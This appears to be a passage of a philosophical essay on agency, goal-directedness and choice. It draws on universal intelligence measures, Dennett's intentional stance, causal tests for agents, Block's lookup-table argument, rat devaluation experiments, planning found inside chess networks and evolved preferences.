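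Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change the ranking. They pointed out that one machine can imitate another by running a translation program, so the change adds at most a fixed number of bits to any environment's complexity. Those bits matter little when measuring the complexity of a very long program, but they can change the score a great deal, because 20 extra bits reduce an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. They expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents.

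Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how large the difference can be if nothing restricts the choice of machine. They consider AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score but that no computer could run. Whatever first action AIXI takes, we can describe an environment that never gives reward after that action and gives full reward forever after any other. If we pick a reference machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999.

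Leike and Hutter also describe an environment that stops all reward as soon as an agent departs from some chosen rule. If we give that environment enough weight, any rule that a computer could follow, even "do nothing", can score as close to the maximum as we like. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. If someone uses such a machine to rate an agent that does nothing as highly intelligent, we learn more about the machine than about the agent. But nobody has found a way to say which machine is the natural one. We could require that a standard computer be able to imitate the machine with a short program, but then somebody has to choose the standard computer. So some rankings of agents may be better than others, but we can't choose among them by mathematics alone.

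We might also question the preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for this formula. A measurer who agreed could weight environments by how often the agent will meet them, which would make a heater's score depend on the local weather. Anyone building a practical test has further choices to make, because no program can calculate K exactly. Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that building a test from the definition isn't straightforward.

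### Capable agents that don't want the reward

The measure can give a low score to a capable agent that pursues a different goal. The lowest possible score belongs to what Leike and Hutter call AIXI's "twin sister", which minimizes reward. They point out that this is just as hard as maximizing reward, since replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns one task into the other. The agent with the lowest intelligence score is therefore as skilled as the agent with the highest.

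*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) extends the framework to negative rewards and accepts that some agents then have negative intelligence. It also shows that, on suitable reference machines, an agent that ignores rewards scores exactly 0. Each environment can be paired with one in which every reward has the opposite sign. An agent that ignores rewards behaves the same way in both, so if it earns 0.8 in one, it earns −0.8 in the other, and these cancel out if the two environments have equal weights. The paper considers ignoring the sign of the final score, which would make AIXI only as intelligent as a twin that treats rewards as punishments and punishments as rewards. An agent that ignored rewards would still score 0, however well it pursued something else.

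Suppose a rat that has just eaten goes into a maze with cheese at the end. It ignores the cheese, finds a gap in the wall and escapes. It scores 0 on the maze, but a sensible psychologist wouldn't conclude that it was stupid. She would test it again when it was hungry, or find out what else it wanted. Legg and Hutter warn that tests of animals may reflect human motives. But if the measurer has to choose a reward that suits the rat, she is no longer free to choose whatever goal she likes.

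Legg and Hutter admit that, strictly speaking, reward is an interpretation of what happens in the environment. In humans this interpretation is internal, like the pain of touching something hot, so they ask whether reward should be part of the agent instead. They reply that an agent with complete control over its reward could give itself the maximum, perhaps as people do when they take drugs. They think a separate goal system between agent and environment would be more accurate, but they make it part of the environment for convenience. So even for them, the objective's location is partly a matter of convention. As with Russell and Norvig's external measure, the goal system could still be the agent's own, perhaps as part of the rat's brain.

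The best defence of the formula is that it suits the people who would use it. Legg and Hutter want to build powerful and flexible machines, and a machine that ignores the rewards we give it is of little use to us. That is a good reason to give it a low score when deciding what to buy, but the score doesn't show that the machine can do little. To find out how well it pursues its own goals, we'd first have to find out what they are, if it has any.

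### The intentional stance

Dennett answers that we find out by seeing which description works. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. From the *design stance*, we assume it will do what it was built to do, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without having to open it. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants, given those beliefs.

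In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views of what it is to have a belief. Realists think it is like having a virus, an objective fact about what is inside a person. Interpretationists think it is like having style or talent, where the answer may depend on who is judging. Dennett tries to combine the two views. He holds that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and well, but that whether it does so is an objective matter.

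Dennett imagines a Martian who knows physics so well that he can predict people's movements particle by particle. The Martian and an Earthling watch a woman answer the phone. Her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner, and she asks him to buy some wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction after an enormous calculation and is amazed that the Earthling could do it without one. The husband could have taken many roads and gone to many shops, and nearly all of these routes would have ended with a bottle of wine at the door. Dennett thinks the Martian is missing a real pattern, which we can see only by thinking about what people want.

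The obvious objection is that we could describe anything this way. Dennett imagines saying that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, which correctly predicts that it won't move. He replies that we could already predict this without mentioning beliefs, so the description gains us nothing.

A blog post, *The Intentional Stance* (2014), objects that Dennett can't say that being an intentional system just means that someone can successfully regard you as one, and also appeal to objective limits on when we may do so. But these claims seem compatible. Whether a hill is too steep to cycle up depends on the cyclist as well as the hill, but for any given cyclist it is an objective fact. Similarly, whether a description is useful may depend on what the describer knows and can calculate, but the behaviour it has to predict doesn't.

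### Devices and agents

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this comparison into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They call something a *device* if we describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* if we describe it by the goal it pursues. A stone is better described as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if it's too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that plays well even without looking ahead. The network is easier to describe by its goal of winning than by its rule, which is a vast list of numbers.

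Let G be the probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed behaviour, and D the probability that the device descriptions give to it. Each is an average over many possible goals or rules. If we start by thinking that the two kinds of description are equally likely, then by Bayes' rule

P(agent, given the behaviour) = G / (G + D)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle can be described as a device that follows a table giving its next move for each combination of its last move and what is in front of it. It can also be described as an agent that heads for one of the balloons, usually by a shortest route but with occasional mistakes.

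When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description won by more than 250 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, G was about 1.2 in 100,000 and D about 1.3 in 100 million, so the agent description won by about 940 to one. An agent can be imperfect and still count as one. The triangle once took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, and the agent description still won by about 98,000 to one, because the balloon was hard to reach by following any simple table.

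In another test, the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon, then turned and went to the green one. The device description won if the describer assumed that an agent keeps the same goal throughout, but the agent description won if the describer allowed for a change of mind, with enormous odds in both cases. The describer's assumptions about agents can therefore reverse the verdict on the same behaviour.

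The starting odds matter too, though more evidence can overcome them. Suppose an observer thinks that only one moving thing in a thousand is an agent. After watching the trip to the magenta balloon, she would give the triangle just under a 50 per cent chance of being an agent, while Orseau and colleagues, who start from even odds, would be almost certain. After the longer trip to the blue balloon, her estimate would rise to about 99 per cent.

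The describer's computing power also matters. An observer who ignores computation time can treat any agent as a device whose rule is "work out the best action for this goal and take it". The device description is then longer than the agent description by at most a fixed amount. Like Dennett's Martian, such an observer would have much less need for the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest counting computation time as well as length when comparing descriptions.

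*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) acknowledges testing its method only in small grids. A more basic limitation is that the method uses only behaviour. The forecasting heater and the threshold heater would get the same result as long as the price of fuel stayed the same, though only one of them compares costs. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour can't settle the matter, because outside obstacles may stop a system from doing what it otherwise could. Someone who is completely paralysed may have plans and make decisions, but a record of her movements would look like an inanimate object's.

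*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that tests of a system's internal states still depend on the describer's assumptions about what those states mean. Tests of behaviour and tests of internal states also both have trouble distinguishing a goal from a more specific version of it, such as "save the crop" from "save the crop if it's worth more than the fuel". Instead of comparing predictions, *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) checks whether a system's physical workings are consistent with its having certain beliefs and acting on them in the best way for a certain goal, but someone still has to propose the goal first.

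### Four choices that a describer makes

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can't measure a system's agency until we have made four choices, which they call a *reference frame*. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency and argue that each depends on a choice.

Whoever describes an agent has to draw a boundary around it. The physicist Niels Bohr observed that a person holding a stick can use it as part of the body or treat it as an object. Similarly, the boundary around a learning program that contains a neural network could include the whole network or only its last few layers. What counts as the best behaviour for the agent can change with that choice.

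The describer also has to choose the causal variables, the factors that may affect one another. This choice helps determine whether the system is the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its movement, while a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball doesn't. But causal tests for agents can give different answers when the same situation is described with different variables. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticised one such test for giving different answers to two ways of writing the same causal model, and claims to have corrected this. The correction removes one source of arbitrariness, but the describer still has to decide which variables to include.

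We also need a test for goals, because some goal fits any behaviour. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have the goal of doing so, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. Mathematically, a reward of 0 for everything is consistent with any behaviour, since no action is then worse than another. The test has to rule out such goals, perhaps by preferring simple ones. Even this may not be enough, since someone who loses every game of chess could be a bad player who wants to win or a brilliant one who wants to lose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that simplicity alone cannot settle such cases.

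Finally, the describer has to decide what counts as adaptation. The forecasting heater does different things on cold and mild nights, which could count as adaptation, but it applies the same rule all winter. Abel and colleagues argue that we can call any such rule adaptive or fixed, depending on which changes in behaviour we count.

They argue convincingly that someone has to make these choices, but less convincingly that the choices are arbitrary. Several of their claims are only that some or many systems allow more than one plausible frame. This doesn't show that every frame is equally good, or that changing the frame would change the verdict on every system. They leave open how to select a frame, but suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be the right principle. If it is, there is a reason to prefer some frames to others.

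The comparison with physics is also limited. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the platform, but physicists can calculate either speed from the other, and they know which quantities stay the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues leave the mathematics of their frames for later work, so we don't yet know whether anything about agency stays the same when the frame changes.

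Barandiaran and colleagues would have a particular reason to object, because they meant their conditions to apply without an observer. We can draw a line around half a bacterium, but that half won't keep rebuilding itself. Abel and colleagues could reply that we chose to care about rebuilding. That is true, but the choice is about what to mean by "agent", and once we have made it, the bacterium's chemistry determines where the boundary is.

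*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) rejects the describer's role for a different reason. It argues that a theory of agency has to explain how an agent initiates its actions, and so prefers what it calls agent determinism to the intentional stance. Accurately predicting when someone will leave the house doesn't by itself explain how they initiate that action.

### Rocks, describers and heaters

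If agency depends on a frame, perhaps a rock is an agent too. Abel and colleagues' argument allows this, since somebody could adopt a frame in which rolling downhill counts as pursuing a goal. Dennett, and Orseau and colleagues, have a better answer: we can describe the rock this way but gain nothing by it. Each time we tilt the hill and the rock rolls the other way, we have to give it a new desire to match what we could already predict from the slope. The husband's desire stays the same when we block his usual road, because he'll find another way to bring home the wine.

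This answer works for rocks, but it leaves thermostats on the borderline and makes usefulness to a describer part of what it is to have a goal. The describer presumably has goals too. If something has goals only relative to somebody's purpose in describing it, then the describer's purpose depends on another describer, and so on. Tash could accept a similar regress because he was asking who judges an agent, and a judge can do the job without being judged. A regress about whether anyone has a purpose at all is harder to accept.

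Dennett can avoid this problem by saying that a goal requires only a pattern that would help someone predict the behaviour, whether or not anyone is there to use it. The husband would then still want to bring home the wine if the Earthling and the Martian had never arrived. But this makes the goal mainly a fact about the husband, which the describer only detects. The view that the location depends on the describer is therefore most plausible for borderline cases, where two descriptions work about equally well.

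Wherever we draw the agent's boundary, the engineer compared the costs and the heater didn't. That calculation took place outside the agent if we draw the boundary around the fixed heater, and inside it if we include the engineer. We may prefer the wider boundary when we want to know why the greenhouse is well run, and the narrower one when we want to know which part to replace. Two people could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the heater chooses to switch on.

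## Whether a choice made in advance is the agent's own

As long as fuel costs 20, the forecasting heater and the threshold heater behave alike, though only the forecasting heater compares costs. Someone who judges devices only by their behaviour will say that both heaters choose or that neither does. But a person who thinks it matters how that behaviour is produced can say that the forecasting heater chooses, while the threshold heater carries out a choice the engineer already made.

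### A machine that looks up its replies

Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that it does matter how the behaviour comes about. He starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Suppose the test lasts an hour. English has a finite number of words, and people can type only so many in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers goes through them all and stores every conversation in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps judging the replies by what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. When the judge responds, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences typed so far, and so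 on.

This machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that exact conversation, so the cleverness is the programmer's. Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he can play chess.

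Block says that if we built a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own and not its designers', just as ours is our own even if our parents worked hard to produce it. He therefore disagrees with Tash, who treats the designer as the one who chooses whenever we regard an agent as an algorithm running on a machine. For Block, it matters whether the designers chose the particular reply in advance or only gave the machine a way to find replies.

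In a footnote, he adds that the same machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, with no programmers whose intelligence it could display. So the machine is unintelligent mainly because it only looks things up, and the programmers explain why its replies are good anyway. We can therefore conclude that a device isn't choosing even if we can't find anyone who chose for it.

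### Whether the table could exist

Nobody could build Block's machine. He cites an old estimate of about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Suppose only 10^15 of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were simply the capacity to converse sensibly, nothing in any possible universe could have that capacity and lack intelligence. He also suggests that the machine could be made smaller by using Basic English, which has only 850 words, or by storing conversations as a branching tree, with one copy of each shared opening.

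This is a good reply to someone defining intelligence. But a real agent that deals with a very wide range of situations can't rely on a table, any more than a chess machine can. It must either work out what to do at the time or follow a rule that covers many cases, as the threshold heater does.

Dennett responded to Block by amending the definition to require that a system produce its sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search, in which every extra step multiplies the work. Block answers that this concedes his main point, since the amended definition refers to what goes on inside the system. He also thinks humans may not meet the definition if it requires avoiding the explosion altogether, because our methods may only postpone it. But if postponing it for long enough is acceptable, a cut-down version of the table might pass.

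Block seems right that this is a concession, but Dennett may not need to regret it. In our universe, someone who has a long and varied conversation with a machine of ordinary size can be confident that it isn't just looking up whole conversations. It is harder to tell how a heater works from its behavior, because a heater does so little.

### Changing what an action does

We can learn more about such simple devices by changing their situation. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that a system is an agent if it would adapt its *policy*, the rule by which it acts, when its actions affected the world differently. A firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to price will probably change its prices. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe won't change if the pipe gets wider.

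Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it was heading for with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it heads left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose someone puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten. The two chances swap, and a mouse that learns this over repeated trials will start heading left. It should also start heading left if the cheese is usually on the right but the ice becomes so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four.

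Kenton and colleagues think this works better than the method of Orseau and colleagues, which compares descriptions of what a system actually does. That method might count the rock as an agent because it happens to be in the best possible place. It also works poorly for a system that makes a single yes-or-no decision, because describing such simple behaviour by its goal can't shorten the description.

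The two heaters get different results on the causal test when the price of fuel doubles to 40. Once someone has entered the new price, the forecasting heater switches on only when the chance of frost is above 0.4, so it passes the test for this change. The threshold heater still switches on above 0.2, so it fails.

The two heaters would still differ if the threshold heater had a dial that the engineer could turn from 0.2 to 0.4. Both would then follow the new policy, and both would have needed a person to adjust them. But whoever adjusts the forecasting heater only has to know what fuel costs, because the heater works out the policy from the price. Whoever turns the dial has to work out the policy first, by dividing 40 by 100.

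Kenton and colleagues also consider a heater that has been reversed so that it cools the room. An ordinary thermostat would keep switching it on when the room was cold. The forecasting heater would do the same, chilling the greenhouse on the nights when frost was most likely. It adapts to a change in the cost of its action but not to a change in the action's effect on temperature.

### Counting whoever made the device

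According to Kenton and colleagues, whether a thermostat is an agent depends on whether we include the process that created it. The thermostat alone isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the heater's effect were reversed. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the reversal, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Once training stops, the policy is fixed and generally won't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

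They think that we often need to include the creation process when looking for goal-directed behaviour, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. By this standard, the threshold heater and the engineer together are an agent, and so are Block's machine and its programmers. The same reasoning seems to apply to the lizard that digs itself in at dusk. If the soil began to flood every night, a lizard with a fixed habit would dig and drown, but over many generations selection would favour lizards that stayed on the surface. The lineage would pass a test that the individual lizard fails, even though natural selection doesn't want anything.

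Including the creation process helps explain why a behaviour suits its circumstances, but it doesn't make the choice the device's own. A doorstop considered together with its owner would also pass, since the owner would get a heavier doorstop if the door became heavier, yet we wouldn't conclude that the doorstop had chosen its weight. If a system passes only when we include its maker, that is evidence that the maker made the choice.

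*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* deliberately leaves the creation process out of its definition, so it would classify two identical heaters the same way even if an engineer built one and lightning produced the other. It also lets a machine with no outputs have "actions" within the interpretation that affect nothing outside it. That seems too permissive for our purposes, since such a machine never switches anything on.

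Like other causal tests for agents, Kenton and colleagues' test depends on which variables we include in the model. They note that if we leave out a decision but include the things it directly affects, the test will label those things as decisions. This is a good reason to include the engineer who set the heater's threshold, because if we include the threshold without the engineer, the test will label the threshold as a decision.

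### Rats that stop pressing

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett ranks animals by how they adapt. *Darwinian* creatures have behaviour fixed by their genes, and those whose behaviour suits their environment less well tend to die through natural selection. *Skinnerian* creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out different actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards. *Popperian* creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, try out actions in an inner model first, so a bad plan can fail there without killing them. *Gregorian* creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use tools from their culture, especially words.

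The lizard, as described, is Darwinian. A rat that presses a lever for food could be Skinnerian, pressing because that has brought rewards in the past, or Popperian, pressing because it expects a pellet and wants one. The pressing looks the same either way, so psychologists distinguish the two by making the pellet unpleasant after the rat has learned to press, a procedure called *outcome devaluation*.

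In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then gave some of the rats pellets without the lever and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After a few pairings, these rats ate fewer pellets. Other rats received the pellets and the injections at separate times, so they had no reason to connect the two. Adams and Dickinson then let all the rats press the lever again but withheld the pellets, because a rat that received a nasty pellet for pressing could have learned from that to stop.

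The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed the lever less than the others. If training had taught them only the rule "press when you see the lever", the illness shouldn't have affected their pressing, because they had never been ill after pressing. They seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now bad.

In 1982, Adams compared rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever with rats that had earned 500. After the pellets became unpleasant, the first group pressed less, while the second kept pressing about as much as rats that still liked the pellets. So longer training apparently turned a choice into a habit, and the same animal could move from Dennett's Popperian rank back to his Skinnerian one. However, this effect may not be reliable. López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite Adams for it but also cite contrary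 evidence from Colwill and Triola (2002).

Other experiments test whether devaluation affects a particular action or just makes a rat less active. When rats learn to press one lever for pellets and another for sugar solution, and then eat their fill of one food, they normally press the lever for that food less. Rats with damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain, pressed both levers less. This suggests that the region helps a rat connect a change in a food's value to the action that produces it.

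But a rat's values aren't always up to date. Bernard Balleine trained rats to press for a new food when they weren't hungry, then tested them when they were hungry, again without giving them any food for pressing. Hunger alone had no detectable effect on how much they pressed. They pressed more only if they had already eaten that food while hungry. Until they had done so, they were like the forecasting heater before anyone has entered the new price. But the rats could learn the new value themselves by eating the food, whereas a person has to update the heater.

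### Chess without search

Chess programs traditionally choose a move by searching through possible continuations. Stockfish, one of the strongest, uses a small neural network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to train a larger network to play well without searching at all. They took 10 million human games, had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position, and trained the network to predict these estimates. A single copy of Stockfish would have needed about 24 years to produce the roughly 15 billion estimates.

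Their largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans, which is about grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles. It couldn't have done this by looking up stored answers, as Block's machine does, because only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in its training data. So in most positions, neither a person nor Stockfish had chosen its move beforehand.

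The program still compares its options, although it doesn't search. The network predicts the chance of winning for each legal move, about thirty in a typical position, and the program plays the move with the highest prediction. This is like the forecasting heater's comparison, except that the program's predictions come from training on Stockfish's searches. Stockfish did much of the computation for those predictions in advance, but the program makes the choice during the game.

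Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to predict Stockfish's preferred move directly. Such a network doesn't have to score each move separately, so from the outside it looks more like the threshold heater. But it might compare moves or look ahead somewhere in the many layers of calculation between its input and its output.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this inside Leela Chess Zero, another strong program. Leela normally searches, but they studied only the network that suggests moves, which takes a position and, in a single pass, gives every legal move a probability. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks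 ahead, it should represent the rook's move before the knight has moved.

The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board, so Jenner and colleagues could change one square at a time. They replaced its numbers with those from a slightly altered position and watched how the network's output changed. In a middle-to-late layer, changing the square of the player's second move (h4 in this example) had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. Changing most other squares had much less effect.

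They also found a part of the network that carries information from the square of this later move back to the square of the first move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, removing a single number from this part had an effect at least as large as cutting the probability of the right move from 50 to 18 per cent. A simple program that read the network's internal numbers predicted the player's later move 92 per cent of the time.

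These results are strong evidence that the network uses information about future moves when choosing the present one in difficult puzzles, but they don't show that it does so in every position. Jenner and colleagues also didn't test whether it compares several lines of play. Following a single line would be enough to anticipate the checkmate, but choosing usually involves weighing an alternative.

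### More recent work on planning inside networks

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested whether the same network represents alternative lines, using 609 puzzles with more than one promising line. Interfering with the squares that mattered for one line often made the network switch to the other, as we would expect if it had represented both. Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves, though those of the seventh were faint. How far the network looked ahead depended a lot on the kind of position.

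But a network can work out a good move and then not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off at each layer the move that Leela's network would have played if it had stopped there. They found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move and the final output was wrong. Most of the solutions began with a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent of the puzzles the network replaced the right move with a quiet one. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles. In 97 per cent of them, another part of the network, which estimates the chance of winning, rated the position after the right move higher than the one after the move it played.

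Sandmann and colleagues suspected that training had given the last layers a general preference for safe play, which is usually sensible. When they adjusted the network's internal numbers to weaken this preference, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong. So the network contains both a calculation about the current position and a preference formed over many earlier games. It is like a rat that has learned the pellets are bad but still presses the lever out of habit, except that in the network both processes operate within a single move.

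Researchers have found planning in other trained networks too. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, builds a route in its internal numbers. Strengthening the relevant connections extended the plan, and the network then solved a level. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) cautions that studies of planning in games are specific to one task and to a fixed number of steps ahead.

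Language models can also settle on a later word before producing the words that lead up to it, as when a model writing verse picks a rhyme before it starts the line. Lindsey and colleagues traced such planning inside a company's private model in 2025, and *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports finding the same mechanism in openly available models. "Prolepsis" here means an early commitment that the model doesn't later reverse. If this is right, the model itself makes the choice, a few words before the choice takes effect.

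*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) compares networks trained to find their way around small grids. One learned from random walks, and by its eighth layer it seemed to have a map that it could use without going back to the list of directions it had followed. Others learned from shortest paths and kept relying on that list. An engineer who chooses the training data may therefore influence whether a network works from a reusable map of its surroundings, without choosing its individual moves.

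### Whether this is a matter of degree

We can compare agents by asking which changes in the world they would adapt to. The threshold heater adapts to a new forecast. The forecasting heater also adapts to a new price. A gardener with a stove adapts to both, and also to a hardier crop or a neighbour who offers to take the plants indoors. So the gardener does more of the choosing than the forecasting heater, which does more than the threshold heater. We can rank them this way without deciding exactly where choosing begins.

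We can't rank every pair of agents in this way. For example, there may be no answer to whether Leela's network or the forecasting heater chooses more. The network looks several moves ahead, but its only input is a position, so it can't be given a new rule for how knights move. The heater does only one multiplication, but it can take a new price as input.

An agent makes a choice only if it represents an option it doesn't take and that representation affects what it does. The effect can be of any size, so there is no sharp line between agents that choose and agents that don't. The fixed heater, which runs every night, clearly doesn't represent another option, while a gardener who thinks about staying in bed does. In Leela's network, the expected result of a move sometimes decides which move it plays and sometimes only makes that move a little more likely.

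Whether an earlier choice was an agent's own doesn't depend on how much the agent chooses when it acts. Suppose a woman decides one summer, after looking at the accident figures, never to drive over a certain pass in snow. When it snows there in January, she turns back without weighing anything up. She follows a rule, much as the threshold heater does, but the decision is hers because she made it. The rat with 500 rewarded presses is a less clear case. It may no longer be pressing to get a pellet, but it formed the habit through its own presses and meals, and it probably wanted the pellets at the start.

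The two chess networks differ in a similar way. Leela learned largely from games against itself, in which its network guided the search for each move, while the network of Ruoss and colleagues learned from Stockfish's evaluations. If we treat Leela's network and its search as one system, its preference for safe moves came partly from that system's own earlier choices. The other network's preferences came from the choices and evaluations of other players and another program. No person chose each move for either network, as a programmer chose each reply for Block's machine, so no programmer can take credit for a particular sacrifice as Block's programmer can for the pun.

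## Whether human aims differ from what selection favoured

People inherit tastes and fears that helped their ancestors to reproduce, but someone can inherit all of these without wanting to reproduce. If people's aims differ from fitness, judging a person's intelligence by their own aims may give a different result from judging it by fitness.

### Carrying out adaptations

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued in 1992 that organisms carry out their adaptations rather than pursue fitness. An *adaptation* is an inherited trait that spread because it helped earlier members of the species to reproduce. On this view, the lizard that digs itself in at dusk does so because the light is fading, not because it is trying to have more young. It would keep digging even if the climate warmed and the frosts stopped.

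Cosmides and Tooby, in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, describe how male mice avoid killing their own pups. Males often kill pups that aren't theirs, which lets the mother conceive again sooner. A male's first mating starts a timer in his brain that counts off the days of a typical pregnancy, and he stops killing pups several days before any of his own could be born. He doesn't need to know that he is a father. If he had never mated but fathered pups by artificial insemination, the timer would presumably never start, and he might kill them.

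Cosmides and Tooby also propose two definitions of intelligence. A system has *dedicated intelligence* when it is well designed for solving a particular set of adaptive problems (roughly, recurring problems that affected its ancestors' reproduction). It has *improvisational intelligence* to the extent that it is well designed for solving adaptive problems and has parts designed to exploit new or passing local conditions. In both definitions, the design comes from past natural selection. The mouse's timer has only dedicated intelligence. They think humans have both kinds, but that much of the intelligent pattern in human thought and behaviour comes from dedicated programs.

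Carrying out an adaptation can involve wanting something. Hunger is an adaptation, and a hungry woman who plans a meal is pursuing an aim of her own. So Tooby and Cosmides's claim is compatible with people having aims, and implies only that fitness need not be one of them. But it doesn't explain why selection would favour animals that want food or company over animals that want as many descendants as possible.

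### Why selection would favour a taste for food

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, argue that selection can adjust a taste much more easily than it can build in knowledge. Random mutations can easily make a sexual urge stronger or weaker. They are far less likely to produce an animal that knows that a random sexual encounter has about a 2 per cent chance of leading to a successful birth, and that the chance varies with the partner's age and health.

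The paper describes evolution metaphorically as a *mechanism designer*, an economist's term for someone who sets the rewards that guide other people's choices.

In the model, an animal accepts or rejects an option, such as eating some food. It succeeds in reproducing with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. It doesn't know p or q, but it estimates each from a signal. The crucial assumption is that it has to use the same estimation rule for every signal, however reliable the signal is, because selection can't equip it with separate knowledge about every source of information. Success has a utility of 1 and failure 0. Eating has a further utility, y, which selection can adjust.

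Let δ be the animal's estimate of p − q. It eats whenever

y + δ > 0

but it would do best to eat whenever the true value of p − q is above 0. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the most successful taste satisfies

E(p − q, given that δ = −y) = 0

The animal should therefore be undecided exactly when its evidence, read correctly, is evenly balanced. If its own estimates are right at that point, the best y is 0, and the animal gains nothing by enjoying food for its own sake. If they are wrong there, selection favours a liking or dislike that corrects for the error.

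In one example, q is always 1/3, while p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The animal senses p perfectly, but its estimate of q is random, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If it has no taste for food and takes whichever option seems better, it succeeds half the time, no better than if it always ate. The best taste is y = 1/3, which raises its success rate to about 52.5 per cent. An animal that knew q would succeed about 55.6 per cent of the time, so the taste makes up for nearly half of the loss from not knowing q.

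The best taste for an action depends on the errors the animal makes in close cases, not on how valuable the action is. Even a very important action needs no pleasure of its own if the animal already understands and wants its results. Conversely, we can't go more than a few seconds without blinking, perhaps because our ancestors hardly ever had good evidence that they should hold off for longer.

This also explains some conflicts within a person. Many people can resist cashews in the cupboard but not on the table, and would be happiest if somebody took them away. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that a hunter's belief that a hunt is too dangerous is fairly trustworthy, since he can observe the game and the terrain. His belief that he can safely pass up a steak in front of him is less trustworthy, because famine can follow many years of plenty. If leaving visible food feels unpleasant, he is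 more likely to eat the steak, but the feeling doesn't also drive him out on dangerous hunts.

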